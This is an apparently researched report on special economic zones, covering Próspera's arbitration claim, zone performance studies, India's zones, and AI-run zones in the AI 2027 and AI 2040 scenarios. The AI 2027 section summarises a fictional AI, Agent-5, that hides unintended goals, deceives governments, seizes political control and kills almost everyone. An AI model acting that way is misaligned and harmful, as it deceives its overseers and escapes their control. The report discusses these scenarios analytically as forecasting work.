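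Próspera, the best-known ZEDE, is on the island of Roatán. *Próspera* (2026), from the Chilean news site El Mostrador, describes it as a "startup city" financed by Silicon Valley magnates and links it in particular to PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel.

The argument for such a zone starts from Honduras's weak institutions. A government can promise low taxes and fair courts, but its successor can break the promise, and an investor whose clinic or factory will take fifteen years to pay for itself needs the promise to last that long. Separate regulators and courts, like the courts of Dubai's financial centre, make the promise more credible. If zones add most where the rest of the country has weak property rights, as Jin Wang thought China's did, Honduras should gain more than a rich country would. Because the zone is small, its rules do limited damage if they fail, and the country can copy them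 if they work. Its investors also put in their money while the law allowed it, so if the state takes back its promise, other investors will trust it less.

Opponents see ZEDEs as a surrender of sovereignty, and their strongest objection concerns accountability. Shenzhen's officials experimented freely but answered to Beijing, which took back many of their powers in 1985, whereas a company that governs territory answers to its shareholders. People in nearby towns share the island's land, water and roads with the zone but may have no say in its rules. Taxes paid to the zone do not fund the country's schools, and businesses that can use private courts have less reason to press for better public ones. The Dominican export zones may have delayed reform in a similar way. Opponents can also argue against making lasting promises, because if voters cannot undo a law that gives away public powers,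 one legislature has bound all later ones.

The permanence that attracts investors is also what opponents object to most. Próspera covers only part of one island, so it remains unclear whether the economic benefits would be large enough to justify that permanence. ZEDEs were a central issue in the Honduran elections of 2021 and 2025, and the country's Supreme Court ruled against the zones.

The rulings did not close Próspera, which in 2026 still had a site and investors but no secure legal status. In June, El Mostrador reported that it was consolidating its hold on land in Roatán and continuing its arbitration. The special zones were still legally void under the new government in September, according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026). By late October, Tercera Información was warning of a new push to bring them back.

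### How a small zone can make a large claim

Many countries sign treaties promising to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them if the state takes their property. An investor who thinks a state has broken such a promise can often take the claim to an international tribunal instead of the state's courts. Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. A state remains bound by its treaty promises even if its supreme court strikes down a zone's legal basis.

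The amount at stake can be far larger than the zone. Tribunals can award profits that an investor expected to make, as well as money already spent. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a zone and says it would have earned $100 million a year for 50 years. If next year's money is worth 8 per cent less than this year's, and so on, the value of those profits today is

value = yearly profit × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

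With r = 0.08 and n = 50, that is about $1.2 billion, twelve times what the company spent. The forecast is the weak point, because a state can answer that a new zone has no record of profits and that most of the projected profits would never have arrived.

Próspera's $10.7 billion claim is more than three times the $3.14 billion total value of Kaesong's output in its first eleven years. It is also about 16 times the maximum insurance bill South Korea faced for closing Kaesong, which had 54,000 workers.

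Próspera's investors could still lose their claim, or win a small fraction of what they are asking for. Sarmiento (2026) reports in *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en disputa internacional* that in October 2026 an ICSID tribunal found it had no jurisdiction over a $460 million claim against Honduras by JLL Capital, a Mexican company.

Even a weak claim can influence a government. If, hypothetically, Honduras had a one in ten chance of losing and would then have to pay a quarter of the claim, its expected cost would be about $270 million before legal fees. A government facing that cost might prefer to settle, perhaps by letting the zone keep some privileges. Governments considering similar laws have a reason to think about the cost of ending a zone before they create one.

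Honduras withdrew from the arbitration centre ICSID in 2024, but the Próspera case was still moving ahead in June 2026. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) reports that the country rejoined on 16 August and that the president of its central bank said membership helps to provide "clear rules". The new government has thus accepted international arbitration again to attract investment, although the zones remain void under Honduran law.

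## What separated the zones that spread from those that stayed contained

Shenzhen is an unusual zone. Most grow at about the same rate as the country around them, and only a few have led a government to adopt their rules nationwide.

### How the typical zone performs

Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries*, compared the growth of 346 zones in 22 countries between 2007 and 2012. They estimated growth from satellite measurements of light at night because few governments publish output figures for individual zones. When they checked this method on a smaller group of zones, they found that brighter zones had more firms and workers.

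The average zone's light grew 14.7 per cent over the five years, but the median zone's grew only 2.8 per cent, because a minority of fast growers raised the average. A ratio comparing each zone's growth with its country's, equal to 1 when both grow equally fast, averaged 0.98. About 19 per cent of zones grew clearly faster than their country, 55 per cent grew at roughly the same rate and 26 per cent grew clearly more slowly. Zones in Vietnam and Russia grew faster on average than their national economies, but no country's zones had an average ratio above 1.06. R, the ratio of a zone's output to its host's, therefore hardly changed for the typical zone.

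Night light may understate what some zones achieved. The satellite's scale stops at 63, so further growth in a zone that was already that bright would not show up, and a factory that switches from shirts to medical devices may give off no more light than before. The period also includes the 2009 slump in world trade, which hurt exporters. The sample covers only zones between 51 and 998 hectares, and Shenzhen's original zone was more than 30 times as large as the biggest of these.

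Zones grew faster when they were larger, near big cities, close to large markets or in countries that already had more industry. Tax breaks had no consistent relationship with growth.

Investment promotion agencies are not much more positive. When UNCTAD surveyed 120 of them for its 2019 review, 47 per cent said zones had significantly increased foreign investment in their country, while 30 per cent said zones had not. Governments kept opening zones anyway, and more than 1,000 of those UNCTAD counted were less than five years old.

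### Africa's zones

Researchers surveyed firms and interviewed officials in six African countries and four others, mostly in 2009, for *Special Economic Zones in Africa* (Farole 2011). The African zones attracted little investment and created few jobs. Alexianu, Saab and colleagues (2019) point out in *Doing Special Economic Zones right* that, by Farole's figures, zones in Honduras and the Dominican Republic employed 10 to 15 times as many people per head of population as those in Kenya and Ghana.

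Part of the reason was that the African zones were better than their surroundings but still not good enough for investors who could go elsewhere. Firms in these zones lost 44 hours a month to power cuts, half as many as exporters outside them. In the other four countries, firms outside the zones also lost about 44 hours a month, but firms inside lost only four.

Farole found no sign that any of the six programmes had led to wider reform, and none of the governments seemed to be using its zones to test policies. He contrasts them with China and Mauritius, which he says used zones expressly for reform. This is true of China but less so of Mauritius, which merged its two sets of rules mainly because it was losing its trade preferences.

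Many of the African zones were young in 2009, and governments have opened more since. By 2022, 203 were operating and nearly 100 more were under development, according to VoxDev's *Special economic zones in Africa*. These zones are contained, but people living near them have benefited. Azuelos, Boubekeur and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Special Economic Zones in Africa*, compared households in ten countries and found that those within 10 kilometres of a zone had become wealthier, with better housing and utilities. Most of the gains came in a zone's first decade. The zones also helped countries export more sophisticated goods and reach new markets, but did little to widen the range of products or connect African suppliers with one another.

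### India: many approvals, few factories

India passed a law in 2005 that offered zones generous benefits and let private developers build them. By 2014 the government had approved 625 zones, of which 152 were operating, according to Alexianu and colleagues. That year the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, found that the zones had created 285,000 jobs instead of the projected 3.9 million. Rediff (2015) reports that investment reached about two-fifths of the projected amount and exports about a quarter.

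Developers who want a zone approved have a reason to promise many jobs, so part of the shortfall reflects inflated projections. The auditors also found no significant effect on national growth, trade or employment, although the zones had received tax breaks worth 831 billion rupees, or about $15 billion (Mitra-Jha, 2014, *SEZs have failed to deliver, shows CAG report*). But national figures can hide a zone's success, since even Shenzhen was adding only about 0.2 percentage points to China's growth in 1990.

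A later study of Indian zones by Hyun and Ravi was more favourable. According to UNCTAD, they found lasting benefits well beyond the zones' boundaries and that workers and money moved from unregistered firms to registered ones. The gains went mostly to better-paid workers, and unregistered firms lost out.

The Indian government told parliament in August 2026 that 95 of the 372 special economic zones it had formally designated were not operating (Dey, 2026, *More than 25% of notified SEZs non-operational, govt tells Parliament*).

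Developers could also profit from land without building a zone. Suppose a developer obtains 100 hectares of farmland for a zone at $20,000 a hectare, and five years later land nearby sells for $100,000 a hectare. If the government agrees to cancel the zone, the developer can sell the land for housing and make $8 million, none of which goes to the farmers who gave up the land.

The auditors found that developers did much the same. Business Today quotes their finding that developers sought vast areas "in the name of SEZ", had only a fraction designated and later cancelled the designation to profit from rising prices. Scroll.in reports that in six states developers withdrew 52 zones covering 5,402 hectares, 14 per cent of the zone land there, and used the land for other commercial purposes. Land in another 30 zones had sat idle for two to seven years. India had used no more than 62 per cent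 of its zone land as intended, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Land-Acquisition Warnings From India’s Special Zones*.

The central government had already acted against forced sales in June 2007, when it told the states that it would approve no zone for which they compulsorily acquired land after 5 April that year, according to CAG's *Report No. 21 of 2014 (Performance Audit)*. But people had already lost their fields to a zone that never opened, and none of the zone policy's rules had spread to the rest of the country.

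### Six factors compared

The table compares seven of the earlier cases on six factors that might explain why a zone's rules spread beyond it or stayed inside it. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Zone and outcome | Ties to local workers and suppliers | Strong industry outside | One government controlled both sides | Officials gained by extending the rules | Groups profited from the old rules | Rival places put pressure on the host |
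|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen: spread | Workers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they kept their terms | Yes |
| Masan: absorbed | Both | Yes | Yes | Little left to extend | Some | Unclear |
| Mauritius: absorbed | Both | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less over time | Yes |
| Dubai: partly merged | Few before 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, local partners | Unclear |
| Dominican Republic: contained | Workers | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
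| Kaesong: closed | Workers | No | No, two states | No | Yes, the ruling party | No |
| Próspera: void but operating | Unclear | Unclear | No, a company and a state | No | Unclear | Unclear |

### Workers, suppliers and outside industry

A zone that hires many local people and buys from local firms should do more for its surroundings. Frick and Rodríguez-Pose (2019), in *Are special economic zones in emerging countries a catalyst for the growth*, looked for this effect in the same 346 zones. Where a zone's light grew by an extra 10 percentage points, light within 10 kilometres grew by an extra 3.8 points and light within 50 kilometres by an extra 2.2. After they allowed for differences between regions, the link at 50 kilometres almost disappeared. Some of the remaining link may come from other causes, such as a new road or power station that brightens both a zone and its neighbours.

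A large workforce was not enough for Kaesong to change the economy around it, because its workers could not take their skills to other firms. Workers at Masan could leave, and there were Korean firms to hire them. Around half of those trained in the zone went on to Korean electronics firms, according to a study cited by Alexianu and colleagues.

Local purchases don't explain why some zones' rules spread to the rest of the country either. Shenzhen's early factories bought little from the rest of China, yet Beijing copied the zone's land leases. Saint Lucia's plants bought their boxes locally, and nothing suggests that these purchases changed the island's economic policy.

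Firms in the Masan zone found local suppliers and those in the Dominican zones did not, in large part because industry outside Masan was stronger. The same contrast appears between Mexico's interior and its border. The cross-country evidence is mixed. Frick and colleagues found that zones grew faster in countries that already had more industry, but Frick and Rodríguez-Pose found that industry's share of national output made no significant difference to growth around the zones. That share is a crude measure, because it doesn't show whether local firms make the parts that zone factories need.

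Strong domestic industry can also make a zone unnecessary, as it did at Masan. Shenzhen's rules spread in a country where industry was mostly state and township firms, many of which could not have supplied a Hong Kong manufacturer.

### Control of the rules

In all four cases where rules spread or merged, one government had authority over both the zone and the rest of the economy. Beijing could let Shenzhen lease land and then amend the constitution to allow it nationwide. Tunisia fits the same pattern, and UNCTAD reports that it extended its zones' benefits to the wider economy.

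Kaesong's rules came from a bargain between two hostile states. South Korea could not apply them elsewhere in the North, and North Korea's leaders did not want to. Próspera's investors wanted rules that Honduran politicians could not easily change, and such rules made the zone a poor place for the government to experiment.

Yet controlling both the zones and the rest of the economy is not enough. The Dominican government controlled both for decades before it cut tariffs. India's central government writes both its zone law and its ordinary tax law, and it is still deciding how far to open the boundary between the zones and the domestic economy. From 1 April 2026 it reduced duties for one year on goods that zone firms sell at home. *Govt likely to extend SEZ duty relief beyond a year amid low* (Dey, 2026) reports that so few firms used the relief that the commerce ministry was seeking an extension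 by September. *Commerce Ministry calls stakeholders’ meet on June 30 on SEZ issues* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that a 17-member committee is considering larger reforms. When the Dominican government dropped its export requirement, few firms there started selling at home either, so a change in the law may do little for firms without local customers.

### Who gains and who loses

How quickly a zone's rules spread depends partly on whether officials expect to gain from them. Mayors could make money from land leases but expected trouble from labour contracts, and Beijing adopted Shenzhen's land rules nationwide much sooner than its labour rules. Both reforms came from the same zone and government, so neither Shenzhen's growth nor Beijing's power can explain the difference.

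Officials can also gain by opening more zones while leaving the old rules in force everywhere else. China's provinces opened hundreds of zones after 1992, partly to compete with one another for investment. In India, a state that recommended a zone could hope for jobs and the developer for valuable land. Neither had much reason to ask for the zone's rules to apply nationwide.

Governments often choose a zone because groups that profit from the old rules block wider reform. Yusuf (2023), in *It Is Time to Do Away with Special Economic Zones*, recalls that in the 1960s governments thought it impossible to remove all their trade barriers and red tape at once, so they created enclaves with different rules. The groups that had blocked wider reform were still there after the zones opened, as protected manufacturers were in the Dominican Republic.

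But strong lobbies can lose, and a government can sometimes protect them while it changes the rules for everyone else, as China did with its permanent state workers. Mauritius exposed its protected factories to competition after two decades of gradual tariff cuts, although they had long received more help than exporters. Strong lobbies seem more likely to delay change than to prevent it.

Competition from other places is the least reliable of the six. It pushed Mauritius to merge its two sets of rules once Asian clothing makers no longer faced quotas. The Dominican Republic faced the same competitors at the same time, but its zones switched to other products and kept their tax breaks. In UNCTAD's survey, investment promotion agencies named competition from neighbouring countries as the greatest challenge for their zones. Farole warns that governments often respond by increasing tax breaks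 and exempting firms from minimum wages, which is easier than fixing the power supply. Those concessions can keep investors for a while, but they make the zone more different from the host economy.

A combination of three conditions fits the cases better than any single factor. A zone's rules spread where one government controlled both sides of its boundary, officials expected to gain from extending the rules, and the likely losers were weak or kept their old terms. Masan fits only loosely because Korean exporters outside the zone already had similar help, so there was little left to extend.

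### Growth and influence had different causes

Shenzhen grew much faster than Shantou, although both had the same privileges and the same central government. Shenzhen's advantage was its border with Hong Kong, which is consistent with Frick and colleagues' findings on proximity to cities and markets.

Location better explains whether a zone grows, and politics better explains whether its rules spread, so a zone can do one without the other. The Dominican zones grew to supply most of the country's manufacturing jobs without changing national policy for decades. Shenzhen had both a favourable location and a government willing to copy it, so its growth gave reformers in Beijing an argument for rules that might have worked elsewhere too. Alexianu and colleagues add that China was opening its whole economy at the time, which may have revealed an existing strength in manufacturing. Part of Shenzhen's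 apparent success would then be due to the national reforms.

Hong Kong shows that a place can influence its host economy even as its share of output shrinks. It was a British colony until 1997 and has since been part of China, with its own currency, courts and customs border. Its economy was once large relative to the mainland's, but its share of China's output fell steeply as the mainland grew.

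A territory's output can shrink relative to its host's even when the territory is doing reasonably well. Suppose its output equals a fifth of its host's and grows 3 per cent a year while the host's grows 9 per cent. After 25 years, the territory's output has doubled but equals only about a twentieth of the host's.

Hong Kong's influence on the mainland was strongest during the same decades. Shenzhen copied its system of land leases, and Hong Kong firms built many of the mainland's first export factories. The mainland adopted some of Hong Kong's practices but kept its own legal system and the border, so Hong Kong's system spread only in part.

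### How much seven cases can prove

Six factors with two possible values each make 64 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them, so a factor can fit well by luck. If Shenzhen, Masan, Mauritius and Dubai count as zones whose rules spread or merged, and the other three as zones whose rules did not, control by one government matches the outcome in six of the seven cases. The gain to officials also matches in six.

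A meaningless factor, assigned to each case by tossing a coin, would match the outcome in at least six of seven cases with probability 8/128, or 1 in 16. It would fit equally well in reverse, which makes 1 in 8. The chance that at least one of six such factors fits this well is

1 − (7/8)^6 ≈ 0.55

The chance that at least two do is about 0.17. This calculation overstates the evidence for the factors because it treats the cases as independent, although governments learned about zones from one another. It also treats the entries as fixed in advance, although it is easier to see that officials gained from extending a rule when one already knows that they extended it.

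The choice of cases is also a problem. Farole complains that policymakers have relied on the same few case studies, some of them decades old. Zones become famous because they grew, failed or caused a dispute, and the little-known majority in Frick and colleagues' sample may have had the same features.

Single cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for estimating how often a zone's rules spread. Shantou disproves the idea that Shenzhen's privileges would produce another Shenzhen wherever a government offered them, and Kaesong disproves the idea that employing many local people must open up an economy. That estimate would require records from hundreds of zones showing which of their rules governments later adopted elsewhere. The cross-country studies measure night-time light, exports and household wealth instead.

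## AI-run zones in published scenarios and in practice

People ran every zone described so far, and most of those zones grew only as fast as they could hire. In an AI-run zone, AI systems would direct production and make most business decisions, with few or no human workers. None exists yet, so the most detailed descriptions come from scenarios, stories that forecasters write to work out how something might happen. The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, has published two scenarios that include such zones. The zones spread until they reach the places where people live in the first scenario, but stay on a small fraction of the world's land in the second.

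### Zones in the race ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote a story about rival American and Chinese AI companies, with two endings. AI-run zones appear in the "race" ending, in which nobody slows down. The story was their best guess at what might happen, though their median forecasts for AI that powerful were somewhat later than 2027.

By 2028 in the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 is far more capable than any human and advises most of the US government. It hides goals its makers did not intend. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing about the US. Both governments respond by creating networks of special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where they waive red tape and leave the planning to AI.

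These zones employ many people at first. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

Trade speeds up the zones' growth. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a self-sufficient zone economy would double about once a year, and that one trading with the human economy would double faster. A factory can copy itself sooner if it can order steel, motors and cable instead of making them. But the outside economy cannot keep meeting the zones' needs as they grow. If the zones buy inputs worth half their own output, they need half a per cent of what the outside economy makes when they are a hundredth of its size, and a sixth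 when they are a third of its size. The AI in the scenario prepares for this by building mining robots and solar panels before then.

In the "race" ending of the scenario AI 2027, the zones are overcrowded by late 2029, and governments approve new ones around the world. Approval is easy to get because early investors have become trillionaires. By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the new zones and large parts of the ocean, leaving only the areas where people live. The AI controls governments and the media by then, so it gets permission to expand into those areas too. Within a few months it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

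In this story, governments move the zone boundaries themselves, first by adding zones and then by opening the land outside them. The first step resembles what happened in China after 1992, when provinces that stood to gain from zones opened hundreds. The second step depends on an AI that has secretly taken over politics, so the story gives little guidance about a fast-growing zone under a government that still makes its own decisions.

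### How soon a zone could match its host

The size formula used earlier for Shenzhen shows what a one-year doubling time would mean. Suppose an AI-run zone starts with 1 per cent of national output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy doubles every 20 years, roughly the pace that Kokotajlo and colleagues give for the modern economy. R, the zone's output divided by the host's, starts at 1/99. After t years

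R = (1/99) × 2^(t − t/20)

The two are equal when 2^(0.95t) = 99, which gives t = log₂ 99 / 0.95, or about 7.0 years.

Growth looks ordinary at first, with national output rising 4.5 per cent in the first year against 3.5 per cent without the zone, but it reaches 37 per cent in the seventh year. The zone produces 7 per cent of national output after three years, 21 per cent after five and 88 per cent after ten.

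Starting size matters far less than doubling time. A zone that started with 0.1 per cent of output would need 10.5 years instead of seven.

| Zone's doubling time | Years to grow from 1 per cent of output to half |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.4 |
| 1 year | 7.0 |
| 2 years | 14.7 |
| 3.7 years (Shenzhen's average, 1980 to 2019) | 30 |
| 5 years | 44 |

Even between 1980 and 1984, when Shenzhen grew 58 per cent a year from almost nothing, it took about 18 months to double.

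### Could a robot economy double every year?

The case for very fast growth begins with labour. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output because there are only so many people to work the machines. If AI and robots can do the work, the economy can add workers as it adds machines. In their review of models of growth under AI, the economists Trammell and Korinek describe this as capital that can "self-replicate", and find that it typically speeds up growth and lowers workers' share of income.

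How much it speeds up growth depends on how much equipment the zone needs. If output rises in step with capital, then

growth rate = share of output reinvested × (yearly output / value of capital)

A zone whose buildings, machines and robots are worth three years of its output would take about two years to double, even if it reinvested everything it made and nothing wore out. To double in one year, it would need to get by with capital worth about 1.4 years of output. Robots that work through the night would lower the capital needed, since the same building could run three shifts, and so would cheaper robots.

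Kokotajlo and colleagues use comparisons to support the rapid growth in their scenario. A modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Many plants and insects reproduce in weeks, and bacteria in hours. During the Second World War, governments quickly converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and in the scenario, superintelligent AI directs a similar conversion to make robots. Growth speeds up about 30-fold, which would cut a 20-year doubling time to roughly eight months.

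The car factory is the most useful of these comparisons, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a car factory doesn't make car factories and it buys steel, chips and many parts from firms with their own factories. Bacteria show that matter can copy itself quickly, but copying a bacterium doesn't require building a chip plant.

The main argument against one-year doubling, at least early on, is that building things takes time. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that a company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots even if it had a perfect design. Kokotajlo and colleagues broadly agree with Forethought, so the dispute is mostly over how long the slow start lasts.

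Current production suggests that scaling up could take a long time. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output is doubling every six months. A million robots a month would be 750 times the 2025 rate. If all of them were humanoids and the trend held, production would reach that level around 2030, more than a year later than in the scenario. Epoch AI warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Production of robotic arms, the established kind of industrial robot, was 570,000 in 2025 and doubles only every eight years.

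Economic models also tend to give slower growth. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* simulated one economy with autonomous AI agents and another that uses AI only as a tool. The economy with agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster. If the other grew 4 per cent a year, the one with agents would double about every nine years. But in some of the simulations, the economy with agents was thousands of times larger than the other, or more, by 2045.

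These estimates don't settle the question, because they leave out what *AI 2027* assumes. Epoch AI has human engineers and managers running the factories, and RAND models a whole economy rather than a zone that puts nearly all its output into copying itself. The disagreement is about how much better a superhuman planner could design and run a factory. A doubling time of a few years needs only robots that can replace factory workers. Doubling every year also needs much cheaper equipment or much more output from it, and nobody has shown either at scale. The seven years also exclude the time the zone takes to reach 1 per cent of output, about $300 billion a year in the United States.

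### Three kinds of territory in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", came out in July 2026. It is a recommendation to governments, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and to inspect each other's data centres, and most other countries join them in a body called the Consortium. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2035 and allow superintelligence only in 2040. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay on the scenario's land use, quotes its description of the world in 2036, which has three kinds of territory:

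- **Industrial zones**, each with a strip mine the size of a canyon beside a city-sized factory full of robots and empty of people.
- **Arcologies**, tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. They are close to beaches and cities but far enough away to avoid zoning rules.
- **Historic and nature preserves**, which cover the other 99 per cent of the world. Paris, New York and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025, with more tourists.

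If the 99 per cent refers to land, the zones and arcologies share about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly 4,500 times the area of Shenzhen's original zone.

The zones and data centres would account for a far larger share of output than of land. In the scenario, US output grows by a little over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039, or about 34-fold in total. If output outside the zones and data centres kept doubling every 20 years, it would make up less than 4 per cent of the US total by 2039.

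The scenario's zones keep mines, factories and robots away from the places where people live, but they do not preserve human work outside, because AIs can do most office jobs anywhere. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. People outside the zones live on a "citizen's dividend", which the government pays from the sale of permits that firms must buy for robots and computing power.

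### What is supposed to hold the boundary

Under the treaty, Consortium countries agree to restrict AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and to monitor it much as they monitor data centres, according to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. They also let production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

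The zones have a military purpose as much as an environmental one. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that uncontrolled growth could start another arms race. If two rival countries began with equal economies and one grew 150 per cent a year while the other grew 100 per cent, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years. Factories confined to known sites are easier for each side to count. Inspectors could also check that nobody there was using new medical technology to make a biological weapon. Alexander considers keeping giant factories away from people's homes a bonus.

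If the treaty collapses, each country is supposed to lose what it has built. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes China putting its new data centres in Canada and the United States putting its own in Mongolia, where the rival's military could reach them. The treaty also provides for bombing robots or having them destroy themselves, though the LessWrong reviewer wonders how reliable these measures would be.

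The dividend gives people outside the zones a reason to accept them. It starts at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032, or about $12 trillion in all. If firms bought permits for all 80 million robots that year, they would pay $16 trillion. Voters would then have an interest in keeping the permit system, but also in raising the cap if that brought in more money.

The scenario offers less for the preserves. In the scenario, the robot economy moves most of its activity into space, which would take pressure off the land. Existing zoning law also seems to play a part, since developers build the arcologies where the law cannot stop them.

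### Objections to the zones

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* objects that the scenario never describes who pushes for the preserves or who pays for them. Only about 18 per cent of the world's land is protected today, after decades of effort, yet the scenario reaches 99 per cent by 2036. If people left for the arcologies on their own, buildings would decay and paths would close, because historic towns and parks need constant upkeep. If governments planned the change, they would have to deal with people who refused to move. A market might preserve the wealthiest places first and put the warehouses in poorer ones.

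One commenter answered that land-use zoning already slows change in inhabited places so much that they would look like preserves next to the zones. Another doubted that AI industry would need even 1 per cent of the planet's surface. The author replied that planning law was meant to protect the public, and that building arcologies to escape it set a bad precedent.

Zoning explains why Paris might look the same in 2036 without a global conservation programme, and the treaty gives governments a reason to keep industry in places they can inspect. But neither explains who would maintain the preserves, or why a town council would refuse to rezone if a robot factory offered every resident a fortune.

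*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the wider treaty plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments, a problem that would affect the zones too. In the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban. The same could happen over whether a factory counts as "AI-enabled industry". The LessWrong reviewer expects hard bargaining just over what counts as a robot, and is unsure what to make of the geographical limits.

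The scenario's side replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought that transparency with case-by-case bargaining would still be better than no agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that this is enough. Inspectors can report that a firm has broken the rules, but a government still needs legal authority, courts and officials to make it stop. He thinks the plan gives both countries Chinese-style command over industry and American-style openness, though neither the United States nor China has both.

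Others doubt the growth figures. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sees no realistic path to 50 per cent growth in a single year, the scenario's figure for 2032. The LessWrong reviewer expects 30 to 60 per cent a year under the weaker restrictions that seem likely. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses, finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. That is reasonable for the treaty, which mainly aims to prevent dangerous AI. Slower growth would threaten the dividend more, because it depends on firms wanting tens of millions of robots.

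### What exists in late 2026

Proposals for AI zones in the United States are much more modest than either scenario and mostly aim to get data centres built. OpenAI (2024) put "AI Economic Zones" first in a list of initiatives to speed up AI infrastructure construction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* proposed that the president create "Special Compute Zones" on federal land for data-centre clusters of 5 gigawatts or more, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, and drop clean-energy requirements. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* suggested reusing retired coal sites, which already have grid connections. Britain's AI growth zones and similar schemes in the Gulf are also ways to get data centres built and powered.

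These are zones in the ordinary sense, since they offer builders different rules in a marked area. The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* makes the familiar objections that such zones hold companies to few obligations towards the community and that residents rarely benefit. People would still own and manage the data centres, and customers elsewhere would decide what the computers did. Data centres send their product out by cable, so customs officers at the second line would not hold back AI services as they do physical goods such as shirts.

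The places that run with the fewest people are individual factories. Some Chinese manufacturers operate "dark factories", so called because machines do not need light. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Here's how robots and AI are already reshaping the Chinese economy* describes the steelmaker Baosteel's dark factory in Shanghai, which still has three operators. Baosteel had found 125 uses for AI and planned to reach 1,000. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined.

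Such factories are still exceptions. *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories* (Naked Capitalism, 2026) reproduces and disputes an article from *The Economist* that counts 4.7 million industrial robots worldwide in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. According to the *Economist* article, General Motors tried to build a factory without people in Michigan in the 1980s, but the robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and the company eventually closed it. Today's robots are far better, but in a dark factory people still decide what to make, whom to sell to and when to expand.

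AI is improving quickly at work of that kind. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Newer agents do much better, but a large job requires many successive tasks to go right. If a hypothetical agent had an independent 40 per cent chance of success on each project, it would complete three in a row only about 6 per cent of the time. Running a zone would take thousands of linked decisions. The index also covers only work done on a computer.

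Forethought argues that a company can copy a trained AI far faster than it can build robots. AI may therefore be able to run a zone's offices years before there are enough robots to staff its factories. A zone built in those years would need to hire many people, as the zones in *AI 2027* do at first.

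## Which limits would hold an AI-run zone

Many zones stopped growing partly because they ran short of people. Kaesong could hire only people its commuter buses could reach, and factory owners in Mauritius had to raise pay once unemployment fell. An AI-run zone with enough robots would not face that limit, but its host would lose the wages, which were most of what many countries earned from their zones. The six factors that distinguished past zones from one another would still matter, but most would work differently.

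### Purchases without wages

The hypothetical shirt factory leaves its host $1.50 in wages and 50 cents for boxes and electricity on each shirt. If robots sew the shirt, the host keeps only the 50 cents, and the owner's profit rises from $2 to as much as $3.50, before the cost of the robots. A 43 per cent tax on that profit would raise as much as the lost wages, but most zones offer firms a tax holiday or a full exemption. The revenue would also go to the government instead of to households.

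Skills would also stop spreading from the zone to the host economy. At Masan, workers took their skills with them when they left. In an AI-run zone, the know-how would be in software and machine designs, which the owner could copy to another site in a day or refuse to share, and there would be no line supervisors to resign and open rival workshops.

An AI-run zone's purchases would grow. Suppose it begins with a 250-megawatt data centre, the size of one under construction in Ohio, and its demand for electricity doubles every year. After five years it would need 8 gigawatts, about the output of eight large nuclear reactors, and correspondingly more land, copper and steel. Such a zone might buy far more from its host than garment zones did, but most of the money would go to landowners, mines and power companies, which employ few people relative to what they earn.

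An AI-run zone would compete with everyone else for land and electricity. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities harder to afford even while the economy produces more. How far this goes depends on how fast supply can grow. Robots that install solar panels would increase the supply of electricity, but they could not make more land near a city.

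### Whether the host could keep up

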